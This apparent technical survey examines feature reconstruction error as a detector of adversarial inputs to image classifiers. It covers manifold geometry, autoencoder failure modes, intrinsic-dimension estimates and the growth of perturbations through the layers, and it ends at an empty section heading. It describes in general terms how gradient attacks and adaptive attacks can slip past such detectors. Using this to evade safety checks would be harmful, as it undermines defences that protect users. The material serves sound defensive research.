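# Feature reconstruction error as a sign of adversarial inputs

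## Adversarial examples, hidden layers and the argument for detection

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, in a deliberately chosen way, to make a neural network (a program that learns a task by adjusting many numerical weights to fit examples) give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the familiar example of a panda photograph that the network labels correctly and an altered copy that it labels wrongly, although the two look the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied, they found such an alteration for every image they tried.

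Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. In one test on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that a person could hardly read the digits, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

Defenders can retrain the network on adversarial examples, clean each input before the network processes it, or leave the network unchanged and reject suspicious inputs. Feature reconstruction error is one way to identify suspicious inputs. A developer records the values that the network's internal layers compute for benign inputs, which nobody has altered to cause an error, and fits a second model to reproduce those values. For each new input, the developer measures how badly the second model reproduces the internal values and treats a large error as a sign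 of tampering.

### Layers and small changes

A network is a chain of functions, or layers, each of which takes the previous one's output. Write $x$ for the input and set $z_0 = x$. Then

$$z_k = f_k(z_{k-1}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, L,$$

where $f_k$ is the $k$-th layer and the vector $z_k$ holds the features, or representation, of the input at that layer. In an image classifier one last step turns $z_L$ into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the output. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Nothing but $x$ enters the chain, so once $x$ is fixed all the features are fixed too, and the later ones follow from the earlier ones.

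An attacker replaces $x$ with $x' = x + \delta$, keeping the change within a size limit, $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. Three norms are common. The $L^\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the $L^2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and $L^0$ counts the pixels that differ. A typical $L^\infty$ limit is 8 on a colour scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. All three norms only roughly approximate what a person would notice. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the $L^\infty$ norm is the same whether one corner pixel changes or every pixel changes by that amount.

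Seven attacks recur in the experiments. Most use the gradient of the network's loss, which gives the direction in which small changes to the pixels increase the network's error fastest.

- **FGSM** (fast gradient sign method) takes a single step, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ up or down, whichever raises the loss.
- **BIM** (basic iterative method) repeats that step many times at a smaller size and trims the result back inside the limit.
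- **PGD** (projected gradient descent) is nearly the same procedure, usually from a random starting point; some papers treat the two names as one.
- **DeepFool** repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and heads for the nearest class boundary, which gives small perturbations.
- **Carlini-Wagner** (C&W) solves an optimisation problem that trades the size of the change against the wrong answer's lead, with a setting for how large that lead should be.
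- **AutoAttack** runs a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune and succeeds if any one of them does.
- **Square** needs no gradient: it tries random square patches of colour and keeps those that push the classifier's scores towards an error.

None of these attacks, in its standard form, accounts for a detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows that a detector is present, adds it to the objective, and searches for an input that gets past both the detector and the classifier. Terms for what the attacker knows vary between papers and can mislead. For example, Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, call an attack "blackbox" when the attacker knows everything about the classifier and only the defence's parameters are secret.

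### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a number $s(x)$ for each input and flags the input when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Developers commonly choose the FPR they can tolerate first and derive the threshold from it, which requires only benign data. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) give an exact rule for a target rate $\alpha$. The threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ when the scores of $n$ benign inputs are sorted from low to high. With 999 inputs and a target of 5%, that is the 950th score. The rule's guarantee holds only if future benign inputs resemble those used to set the threshold. If the camera or the weather changes, the real rate may drift from the target.

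To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of adversarial inputs detected against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial input above a random benign one. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and one that separates the two groups perfectly gets 100%.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose one input in a thousand is adversarial and the detector runs at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. Out of a million inputs, it flags nearly 50,000 benign ones and at most 1,000 adversarial ones, so at least 98% of its alarms are false. The AUROC averages over all FPRs, including ones that no operator would accept, so results at a low fixed FPR are often more informative. The AUROC also depends on which inputs the researchers count as benign.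 Adversarial inputs are easier to distinguish from clean test images than from a mixture of clean and noisy ones.

### Where the premise came from

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format used in the CIFAR-10 dataset, consists of 3,072 numbers. Almost all combinations of these numbers look like static. Photographs of cats and lorries vary in far fewer ways, such as pose, lighting, shape and background. The manifold hypothesis is that natural high-dimensional data in general lie close to a manifold, a thin, curved set with many fewer dimensions than the space around it. A curled sheet of paper, for example, is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space.

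The idea that adversarial examples lie off this sheet came from attempts to explain why they exist. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected that description. When they moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the network misclassified it over long unbroken stretches, which fits broad regions of error better than scattered pockets. They attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, and concluded that such models "only behave reasonably on a very thin manifold encompassing the training data". Tanay and Griffin disputed the linear explanation. They argued that the boundary between two classes can separate the data well and still lie close to the sheet, at a slight angle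 to it, so that a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. The three explanations differ on the cause, but in all of them adversarial examples lie where ordinary data hardly ever occur.

In 2017 two groups built defences on this idea that worked on pixels. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a generative model on clean CIFAR-10 images to assign a probability to any image, and found that adversarial images at the 3% limit received systematically lower probabilities. The model had no information about the attacks or the classifier. Random noise also lowered the probabilities but harmed the classifier's accuracy much less, so a low probability did not by itself indicate an attack.

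Meng and Chen trained an autoencoder on normal images and used its reconstruction error to estimate an image's distance from the manifold. An autoencoder is a network that passes its input through a restricted internal code and produces an approximate copy of the input from that code. Their formal definition of an adversarial example requires the input to lie outside the set of naturally occurring inputs, which makes the premise true by definition. The definition at the head of this section requires only a small change and a wrong output, and leaves open where the altered input lies.

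Other researchers had begun to examine the network's hidden layers. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016) used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to summarise the outputs of each convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters across the whole image). A chain of classifiers, one per layer, then separated normal images from adversarial ones.

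*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) shaped much of the work that followed. Earlier work had shown that moving an image carefully along the data manifold can change what it depicts. An adversarial perturbation changes the classifier's answer but not the depicted object, so Feinman and colleagues assumed, on intuition, that it pushes the image off the manifold. They looked for this effect in the last hidden layer, reasoning that deeper layers flatten the manifold and make it easier to model. For each input, they estimated how densely the training examples of the predicted class cluster around its features. As the BIM attack ran on a few handwritten digits, the density for the true class fell and the density for the wrong class rose. This matched their expectation that the features leave one class's region and approach another's without quite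 entering it.

How often the density fell depended on the attack. On CIFAR-10 it was lower than for the original image in 98.8% of cases after a long run of BIM, but in only 70.1% for FGSM. Because the density test would miss an altered input very close to the wrong class's manifold, Feinman and colleagues added a second signal, the variation in the network's answers when random units are switched off. They trained a classifier on both signals, using adversarial and benign examples, and it reached an AUROC between 85% and 93% on three datasets, with noisy images among the benign ones. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) groups their density test with later hidden-layer detectors that instead used a measure of local dimension or a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class.

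Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to all the intermediate layers of a face recogniser in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*. They argued that if an altered image ends up with a different identity, its features must differ from the original's at the intermediate layers as well as the final one. They averaged the features of 40,000 ordinary face images at each layer and measured how far a new image's features lay from each average. They then gave these distances (20 for one network) to a classifier they had trained on distorted and undistorted faces. Many of the distortions were obvious, such as black grid lines or a band across the eyes. Distance from an average is also a cruder measure than distance from a manifold. If benign features formed a ring, the average would lie in the empty middle, far from every benign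 input.

In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) combined the two lines of work by fitting autoencoders to hidden layers. They also stated the premise as two hypotheses to test. The first is that a growing perturbation moves an input mainly away from the manifold and less along it, and the second is that this deviation shows more clearly in hidden layers than in pixels. Yun and colleagues have since used the relation between layers instead of the shape of any single layer, estimating earlier layers' features from those of the last layer.

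### The argument in six claims

Two distances are easy to confuse in this literature. Displacement is the distance between the features of a clean input and those of its altered version. Departure is the distance between one input's features and the feature manifold, the thin set near which benign features lie at a given layer. An alteration that moves features along the manifold can produce a large displacement with little or no departure. A researcher who made the adversarial example has both versions and can measure displacement, but a detector in use receives only one input and can at best estimate departure.

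With that distinction, the case for reconstruction error comes down to six claims.

1. The features of benign inputs lie near a thin set.
2. A perturbation that changes the network's output moves the features far at some layer, even though the input has barely moved.
3. This movement takes the features off the thin set, or breaks the relation that normally holds between the features of different layers.
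4. A reconstructor, meaning a model fitted on benign features to output an estimate of a feature vector, shows the abnormality as a large error.
5. Unusual benign inputs do not show the same error.
6. An attacker who knows about the detector cannot avoid the error and still fool the network.

Detection needs all six claims to hold. Without a thin set, features have nothing to depart from and a reconstructor has no regularity to learn. The second claim concerns displacement alone, and it gives the argument most of its intuitive appeal, because if the output changed, something inside must have changed. The third claim is that this displacement is a departure, and it has two halves, one for each detector design. In same-layer reconstruction, the model compresses and restores the features of one layer, as an autoencoder does, and the design relies on features leaving the manifold. In cross-layer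 reconstruction, the model estimates one layer's features from another's, which can work even when each layer looks normal on its own, as long as the combination is abnormal.

The fourth claim is about the reconstructor, not the network under attack. Training on benign data teaches a model to reproduce benign features well, but does not directly train it to reproduce everything else badly, so a flexible model might reconstruct altered features just as faithfully. The fifth claim must hold for the method to detect attacks rather than anything unfamiliar. A dark photograph or a rare breed of dog is also unfamiliar, and Goswami and colleagues reported that very bright or very dark faces set off false alarms in their system.

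Researchers can check the first five claims on a fixed collection of inputs and attacks. The sixth covers attacks that nobody has written yet. One adaptive attack that fools the classifier and keeps the reconstruction error low refutes the sixth claim for a given detector. Even many failed attacks support the claim only to the extent that the people who built them tried hard to succeed.

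## What a reconstruction error measures

Write $r(z)$ for a reconstructor's estimate of the feature vector $z$. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the two:

$$e(z) = \|z - r(z)\|^2.$$

The formula is the same when the estimate comes from another layer's features, but the geometry is easiest to follow when the reconstructor receives $z$ itself. The formula does not include the feature manifold, so whether a large error indicates that $z$ lies off the manifold depends on how the developer built $r$.

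### The linear case

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the simplest reconstructor. The developer computes the mean $m$ of many benign feature vectors and keeps some of the perpendicular directions in which they vary most, as the columns of a matrix $U$. The reconstructor projects $z$ onto the flat set that passes through $m$ along these directions, so $r(z) = m + UU^\top(z-m)$. The error is the squared length of whatever the projection removes:

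$$e(z) = \|(I - UU^\top)(z - m)\|^2.$$

Suppose that features have three coordinates and that benign features fill the plane of points $(a, b, 0)$. With $m = 0$ and the first two axes as $U$, the error is the square of the third coordinate. If an input has features $(3, 1, 0)$, a perturbation that moves them to $(-2, 1, 0)$ displaces them by 5 but leaves the error at 0, because the new point is also in the plane. Moving them to $(3, 1, 0.4)$ instead displaces them by only 0.4 but raises the error to 0.16.

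Pythagoras' theorem gives the general relation between a clean vector $z$ and its altered version $z'$:

$$\|z'-z\|^2 = \|UU^\top(z'-z)\|^2 + \|(I-UU^\top)(z'-z)\|^2.$$

The left side is the squared displacement. If $z$ lies in the plane, the last term is the squared departure of $z'$, and it is the only part that affects the error. Displacement is always at least as large as departure and can exceed it by any amount.

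Real benign features also scatter a little around any plane, so detection depends on how far an input's features lie from the plane relative to this scatter. If the third coordinate of benign features has a standard deviation of 0.1, their average error is 0.01, and an error of 0.16 stands out. If the standard deviation is 0.4, an error of 0.16 is average.

The plane is also infinite, but the benign features occupy only a bounded part of it. Bouman and Heskes (2025) use this in a proof in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. They start at the outer edge of the projected training data and move outward along the retained directions, so the distance to every training point grows without limit while the error stays at exactly zero. In the example, $(20, 1, 0)$ has zero error even if no benign input has a first coordinate above 6.

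### Autoencoders and distance to the manifold

A nonlinear autoencoder can replace the flat set with a curved one, formed by its decoder's outputs. The encoder $E$ maps $z$ to a code with fewer numbers than $z$ has, and the decoder $D$ maps the code back, so $r(z) = D(E(z))$. The short code, called the bottleneck, stops the network from copying every possible input. Training minimises the average of $\|z - D(E(z))\|^2$ over benign features. If the encoder and decoder were linear, the best solution would project onto the same flat set as PCA.

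Wójcik and colleagues interpret the error as a distance from the manifold. The error equals the squared distance if the decoder's outputs coincide with the manifold and the encoder picks the code of the nearest point on it. If the encoder picks another point on the manifold, the error is larger than the squared distance. If the decoder's surface extends beyond the manifold, the error can be smaller, even zero. The training loss doesn't enforce either condition away from the benign data. The reconstructor's restorable set is the set of points it returns unchanged. Training puts benign features in or near this set. The fourth claim in the argument for detection, that abnormal features produce a large error, requires altered features to stay well outside it.

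*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) describes the aim as low error on data like the training examples and high error in most other places. To achieve this, developers add a regulariser, a restriction or penalty that makes the reconstruction respond as little as possible to changes in the input. Alain and Bengio (2012) explain in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* that the network must respond to movement along the manifold to reproduce two neighbouring benign examples correctly. It doesn't need to respond to movement across the manifold, so the regulariser suppresses that response. An input slightly off the manifold is therefore reconstructed as a point on or near it, and the difference between the two is the error.

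Their main result makes this precise for denoising autoencoders. The developer adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each training example and trains the network to output the original. For an ideal network with unlimited data, Alain and Bengio prove that

$$r(z) - z = \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(z) + o(\sigma^2) \quad \text{as } \sigma \to 0,$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the benign data and $o(\sigma^2)$ stands for terms that vanish faster than $\sigma^2$. The vector $\nabla \log p(z)$, known as the score, points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For small noise, the reconstruction error is therefore about $\sigma^4 \|\nabla \log p(z)\|^2$. It measures how steeply the log density changes at $z$, which is a different quantity from the density itself.

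Near the manifold, steepness increases with distance. Suppose the density falls off across the manifold like a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. At distance $t$ from the manifold, the score has length $t/s^2$, so the error grows with the square of the distance. Alain and Bengio also give a formula for noise of any size, which here yields a residual of length $t\sigma^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. The residual is almost the full distance $t$ if the training noise is much wider than the benign scatter, and a small fraction of $t$ if the noise is much narrower. With very small noise, the network also never trains on points far from the manifold and can behave erratically there.

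Farther from the data, steepness is no longer a reliable guide to distance. The score is zero at the peaks of the density, but also at the bottom of the valleys between them. If benign data form two equal clusters at $-1$ and $1$ on a line, the pulls towards them cancel at 0, and an ideal denoising autoencoder returns 0 unchanged although hardly any data lie there. Alain and Bengio trained a network on 10,000 points along a spiral and found that the residual was close to zero both on the arms and halfway between them. They picked the two runs they show from several for their appearance, so a typical run may look less orderly.

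The result contradicted an earlier view of reconstruction error as an energy, a quantity that is low where data are probable and high elsewhere. *Representation Learning* (2012) likewise warns against equating a low error with a high probability. The valleys matter for a detector because a perturbation that moves features part of the way from one class's cluster to another's could leave them near such a midpoint.

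### Abnormal points that a reconstructor restores

A reconstructor can fail even with perfect training. Suppose, for example, that benign features lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin of a plane. They vary equally in both directions, so a developer who uses PCA has reason to keep both. Then $UU^\top$ is the identity, and the error is zero at every point of the plane, including the centre of the circle and the point $(30, 0)$. Keeping only the horizontal direction is worse, because the benign point $(0, 1)$ then has an error of 1, while the centre, where there are no benign features, has an error of 0. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) notes the related limit that PCA finds the right number of dimensions only when the data lie on a flat set.

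A nonlinear reconstructor that maps each point to $z/\|z\|$ would give an error of $(\|z\|-1)^2$, exactly the squared distance from the circle. Standard autoencoder training may not find it. With a bottleneck of width one, any continuous encoder assigns the same code to some pair of opposite points, even though the angle alone specifies a position on the circle. The decoder then returns the same output for both points, and because they are 2 apart, at least one has an error of 1 or more. A bottleneck of width two avoids this problem, but nothing in the training loss then prevents the network from copying the whole plane.

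Researchers who use autoencoders to find anomalies call this problem outlier reconstruction. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) defines an outlier as an input from outside the support of the data, the region where the density is above zero. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) says an ideal error would rise as the density falls, so that every sufficiently improbable input exceeded some threshold. To come closer to this ideal, that paper sets the objective of learning the distribution of the training data.

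Bouman and Heskes looked for the problem in nonlinear networks. They first trained small autoencoders to compress artificial data with two coordinates into one number. The networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Well outside a single cluster of training points, they found a region where the error was lower than in much of the area the cluster covered. They think this happens because no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network becomes linear there and fails in the same way as PCA. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, avoided this failure, but when the data had two clusters they produced a band of low error between the clusters.

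The same thing happened with images of handwritten digits. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, searched its code space for points with low error, and decoded one. The image shared some strokes with the training digits but was not a recognisable digit. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A network trained on 0 and 1 reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on real digits was 1.61. Both networks used codes of only two numbers, whereas other researchers had attributed outlier reconstruction to codes so wide that the network could copy anything.

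Bouman and Heskes searched for these images deliberately and did not find them in every network. The low-error regions depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and some vanished in one round of training and returned in the next. The experiments also used pixels instead of hidden features. They show that the restorable set can extend far beyond the benign data, but not how often an attack on a classifier that ignores the reconstructor produces an input in that set.

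A developer with only benign data cannot tell from low errors on that data whether a network has this flaw. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for anomalies that the network can reconstruct before relying on a detector, using a gradient-based search when the latent code is too large to inspect. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, similarly warns about expressive autoencoders and advises against treating the error as a calibrated probability of abnormality.

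### How thin the set of benign features is

The usual evidence for the first claim, that benign features lie near a thin set, is the intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that can describe the features without much loss. A widely used estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$. On a $d$-dimensional set with locally constant density, the number of neighbours within a radius $r$ grows as $r^d$. The ratio $\mu_i = r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$ therefore exceeds a value $t$ with probability $t^{-d}$. On a curve, half of the ratios exceed 2, while in 18 dimensions half of them are below 1.04. The maximum-likelihood estimate from $N$ points is

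$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \log \mu_i}.$$

*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) applied the estimator to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Within single object categories, the estimate rose through the early layers, peaked at 100 to 120 in most networks, and then fell. For about 2,000 images from all categories, it was between about 12 and 25 in the last hidden layer, which had 512 to 4,096 units depending on the network. Networks with lower values in that layer classified new images better. The pattern depended on what the network had learned, since the dimension was nearly constant across the layers of untrained networks and grew towards the output in a network trained on random labels.

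The thin set is also curved. In the last hidden layer of the VGG-16 network, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 principal components to cover 90% of the variance, while TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18. To check the estimator, they generated Gaussian data with the same covariances, and its estimated dimension was about a hundred times higher.

The gap between 18 and 200 seriously limits a PCA reconstructor. If a developer keeps 200 directions, features could move off the manifold along roughly 180 of them without changing the error. This is the circle problem on a much larger scale, and it is the best argument for nonlinear reconstructors, despite their own failures.

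More recent work reports similarly low dimensions outside image classifiers. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) applies TwoNN to the hidden layers of transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Twins* (2026) gives a dimension of about 15 for the 768-number features of SigLIP, a model that relates images to text.

These estimates are less reliable than they look and can err in either direction. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) points out that noise can inflate them, and introduces a version of TwoNN that uses more distant neighbours to reduce the effect. Ansuini and colleagues regard values above about 20 as lower bounds.

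*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that a Lipschitz function, which stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, cannot increase the dimension of the data passing through it. Almost every common layer is such a function, so the rise in estimated dimension in the early layers cannot be a rise in true dimension, and the estimator's bias must differ from layer to layer. The paper also shows that the underestimation grows drastically as the true dimension increases.

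Schulte and Rügamer traced the rise in language models to changes in the distances between neighbours. In the early layers, near and far neighbours moved apart by similar amounts, which pushed the distance ratios towards 1 and raised the estimates. The estimates also closely followed a measure of how evenly the variance spreads over linear directions. If this explanation is right, the published curves are a better guide to how many directions a linear reconstructor would need at each layer than to the dimension of the manifold.

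The theorem does not undermine the first claim. If benign images have a low dimension, their features have no higher dimension at any layer. But a low dimension does not guarantee that perturbed features will lie far from benign ones. A sheet of paper crumpled into a tight ball is still two-dimensional up close, yet almost every point inside the ball is near the sheet. Detection requires empty space around the benign features at the scale of the perturbation, and none of these estimates measures that directly.

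Schulte and Rügamer also cite evidence that image data form several separate manifolds, roughly one per class, with different dimensions. A single bottleneck width may therefore suit some classes better than others. Another problem is that a continuous decoder maps a connected code space to a connected surface, which has to cross the gaps between classes. The restorable blend of 0 and 1 seems to lie on the part of the surface between those two classes.

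### How other feature scores differ

Several other scores compare a feature vector with benign ones. They can rank the same inputs very differently, although papers often describe them all as distances from normal data. The table uses the three-dimensional example again, now with benign variances of 4, 1 and 0.01 along the three axes. The latent code is the pair of numbers that the PCA reconstructor keeps.

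| Features | Displacement from $(3,1,0)$ | Reconstruction error | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Norm of the latent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 3.25 | 3.16 |
| $(-2, 1, 0)$ | 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| $(3, 1, 0.4)$ | 0.4 | 0.16 | 19.25 | 3.16 |
| $(20, 1, 0)$ | 17 | 0 | 101.00 | 20.02 |

**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far $z$ lies from the mean in units of the benign spread. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the benign features, $a_i$ as the coordinate of $z - m$ along the $i$-th principal direction and $\lambda_i$ as the variance in that direction,

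$$D^2(z) = (z-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-m) = \sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The PCA error sums $a_i^2$ over only the discarded directions. Mahalanobis distance includes every direction and gives the most weight to those in which benign features vary least. It therefore gives a high score to $(20, 1, 0)$, which the PCA error misses. Both scores miss the centre of the circle, where the Mahalanobis distance is zero. Fitting a separate Gaussian to each class helps when the classes form separate clusters, but not when a single cluster is curved.

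*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) gives evidence that low-variance directions help to reveal adversarial inputs, though they contribute little to classification. A classifier that used only the first 9 principal components of a network's features reached 94.1% accuracy, while one that used components 10 to 512 reached 20.5%. Yet FGSM adversarial examples varied more than benign inputs even along components that explained little of the variance, which also supports the use of a PCA residual.

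*Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* (2021) notes that Mahalanobis distance includes irrelevant variables, which can mask an outlier. With 512 Gaussian directions, the squared distance of benign inputs averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and a departure of four standard deviations in one direction adds only 16. Any reconstruction error that sums over hundreds of units has the same problem.

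**Nearest-neighbour distance** is the distance from $z$ to its $k$-th closest benign example. It requires no assumption about shape, and it gives the centre of the circle a distance of 1. However, it can miss small departures from the manifold where there are gaps between stored examples. If the nearest stored example lies 5 away along the manifold, a departure of 0.4 raises the distance to only about 5.02. A reconstructor that fills the gaps correctly would measure the full 0.4.

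**Density estimates** measure how crowded the neighbourhood of $z$ is. One version is $k/(NV)$, where $N$ is the number of benign examples and $V$ is the volume of the ball around $z$ that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Density is low at the midpoint between two clusters, so this score can flag a point that an ideal denoising autoencoder reconstructs perfectly.

**Local intrinsic dimensionality** estimates the dimension around a single input. If $T_i(z)$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest benign example, the usual estimate is

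$$\hat d(z) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \log \frac{T_k(z)}{T_i(z)}\right]^{-1}.$$

The estimate stays the same if all the distances are multiplied by ten, so it does not measure how far away the neighbours are. It can still rise when a point moves off the manifold. Suppose the three nearest examples lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 along the manifold, which gives an estimate of 1.3. Moving the point 3 units perpendicular to the manifold changes the distances to about 3.2, 3.6 and 4.2, and the estimate rises to 4.4.

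**The norm of the latent code**, $\|E(z)\|$, indicates where an input falls within the range of codes that benign inputs produce. Wójcik and colleagues use it to measure movement within the manifold, and use the reconstruction error to measure movement away from it. The norm is only a partial measure, because two very different codes can have the same norm. When the researchers trained detectors on both quantities, the reconstruction error contributed considerably more.

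## How a small change to the input grows through the layers

The second claim in the argument for detection is that a perturbation that changes the network's output moves the features far at some layer. Simple algebra gives the smallest distance the features at the last layer must move for the prediction to change. That distance can be tiny, so most of the support for the claim has to come from measurements.

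### The least movement that a changed prediction requires

In most image classifiers, the step from the last features to the class scores is linear. The score for class $c$ is $\ell_c = w_c^\top z_L + \beta_c$, where training sets the vector $w_c$ and the number $\beta_c$. Suppose the network assigns the clean input to class $a$ and the altered input to class $b$. The clean input has a positive margin $m = \ell_a - \ell_b$. For the altered input, the same difference is zero or negative, so it has fallen by at least $m$. The constants $\beta_a$ and $\beta_b$ cancel, which leaves

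$$(w_a - w_b)^\top (z_L - z_L') \ge m.$$

The left side is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$\|z_L' - z_L\| \ge \frac{m}{\|w_a - w_b\|}.$$

With a margin of 2 and $\|w_a - w_b\| = 4$, the features must move by at least 0.5, and 0.5 is enough if they move straight towards the boundary between the two classes. If the margin is 0.02, the minimum is 0.005. An attacker who wants the wrong class to win by $\kappa$, as the Carlini-Wagner attack allows, must move the features by at least $(m+\kappa)/\|w_a-w_b\|$. In the first example, $\kappa = 6$ raises the minimum from 0.5 to 2.

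*DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) describes the same two situations without the formula. When the clean input is far from the boundary, an attack has to disturb the deep features heavily. When it is close, a slight disturbance changes the answer, and *DAFAR* gives the feature distance as approximately zero. The second claim is therefore false for adversarial examples that start near a boundary and stop just beyond it.

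These distances also have no fixed unit. If a developer multiplies every feature in the last layer by 10 and divides the weights $w_c$ by 10, the network gives the same answers, but the minimum displacement rises from 0.5 to 5. Whether a displacement is large depends on how widely benign features spread at that layer.

### Why large layer constants do not guarantee growth

A common way to reason about growth uses Lipschitz constants. If layer $k$ never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor $K_k$, then

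$$\|z_L' - z_L\| \le K_L K_{L-1} \cdots K_1 \, \|\delta\|.$$

With 20 layers that can each double a distance, the right side is about a million times the size of the perturbation. It is tempting to conclude that small changes explode in deep networks, but the product is only an upper limit. Consider two linear layers with the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and then} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

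Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the bound for the two layers together is 4. Yet the two layers together return every input unchanged. The first layer doubles a change of $(0.1, 0)$ to $(0.2, 0)$, and the second halves it back to $(0.1, 0)$. A change of $(0, 0.1)$ shrinks to $(0, 0.05)$ and then returns to $(0, 0.1)$. Ten such pairs in a row have a bound of about a million, but their total gain is still 1.

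How much a small change grows depends on whether it leaves one layer pointing in a direction that the next layer stretches. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) shows this in a residual network, a design in which each unit adds a correction to its own input. The paper compares FGSM perturbations with random ones of the same magnitude and finds that the adversarial perturbations grew faster. In the network's third stage, the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones rose sharply towards the end. That part of the network had fewer directions in which a change could grow. But unlike the random perturbations, the adversarial ones were much more closely aligned there than elsewhere with the direction that the stage's last unit stretched most.

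An attacker can find such directions by using the network's gradient. For example, a linear unit might have 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, and weights of 0.01 or $-0.01$. If every input moves by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output rises by about 0.92. If the inputs move by the same amount with random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the output typically changes by about 0.017. This is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples.

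Lipschitz constants are more useful in the other direction, for calculating how little an early layer has to move. If the layers after layer $k$ stretch distances by at most a factor $K$ in total, a changed prediction requires

$$\|z_k' - z_k\| \ge \frac{m}{K\,\|w_a - w_b\|}.$$

With $K = 100$, the minimum of 0.5 at the last layer corresponds to only 0.005 at layer $k$, so early features can stay almost unchanged.

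### An attempted proof of growth

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, try to prove that adversarial changes always grow. Their detector, Layer Regression, predicts deep features from early ones, and they justify it with a theorem about a network with layers $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The theorem assumes that the loss increases with the largest gap between any component of the output and the correct answer. It then states that, for every $n > 1$,

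$$\|a_n(x') - a_n(x)\|_\infty > \|a_1(x') - a_1(x)\|_\infty.$$

The proof begins by replacing the correct answer with the network's own output for the clean input, on the grounds that training has made the two agree. An attack that maximises the loss then also maximises the change in the output, within the limit on how much the input may change. Mumcu and Yilmaz then cite Goodfellow and colleagues for the statement that a perturbation aligned with the weights grows as it passes through the layers, which is what they set out to prove. Maximising the output change does not prove this either, because even the largest possible change in the output may be smaller than the change in the first layer.

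The theorem is also false as stated. The last output is typically a vector of class probabilities, so no component can change by more than 1, but the first layer's values have no such limit. If a developer multiplies the first layer's output by 1,000 and divides the second layer's input by 1,000, the predictions and the adversarial examples stay the same, but a first-layer change of 0.03 becomes 30, which is larger than any possible change in a probability.

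Mumcu and Yilmaz's experiment avoids this problem by dividing each displacement by the sum of the lengths of the clean and altered feature vectors, which removes the units. Using ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 classifier and the PGD attack, they compared the first layer with the layer just before the output and report that the results agree with the theorem. This is evidence of growth in one network under one attack. The abstract of their later version, *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025), uses the term "theoretical arguments", which is a fairer description.

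### Measured displacement

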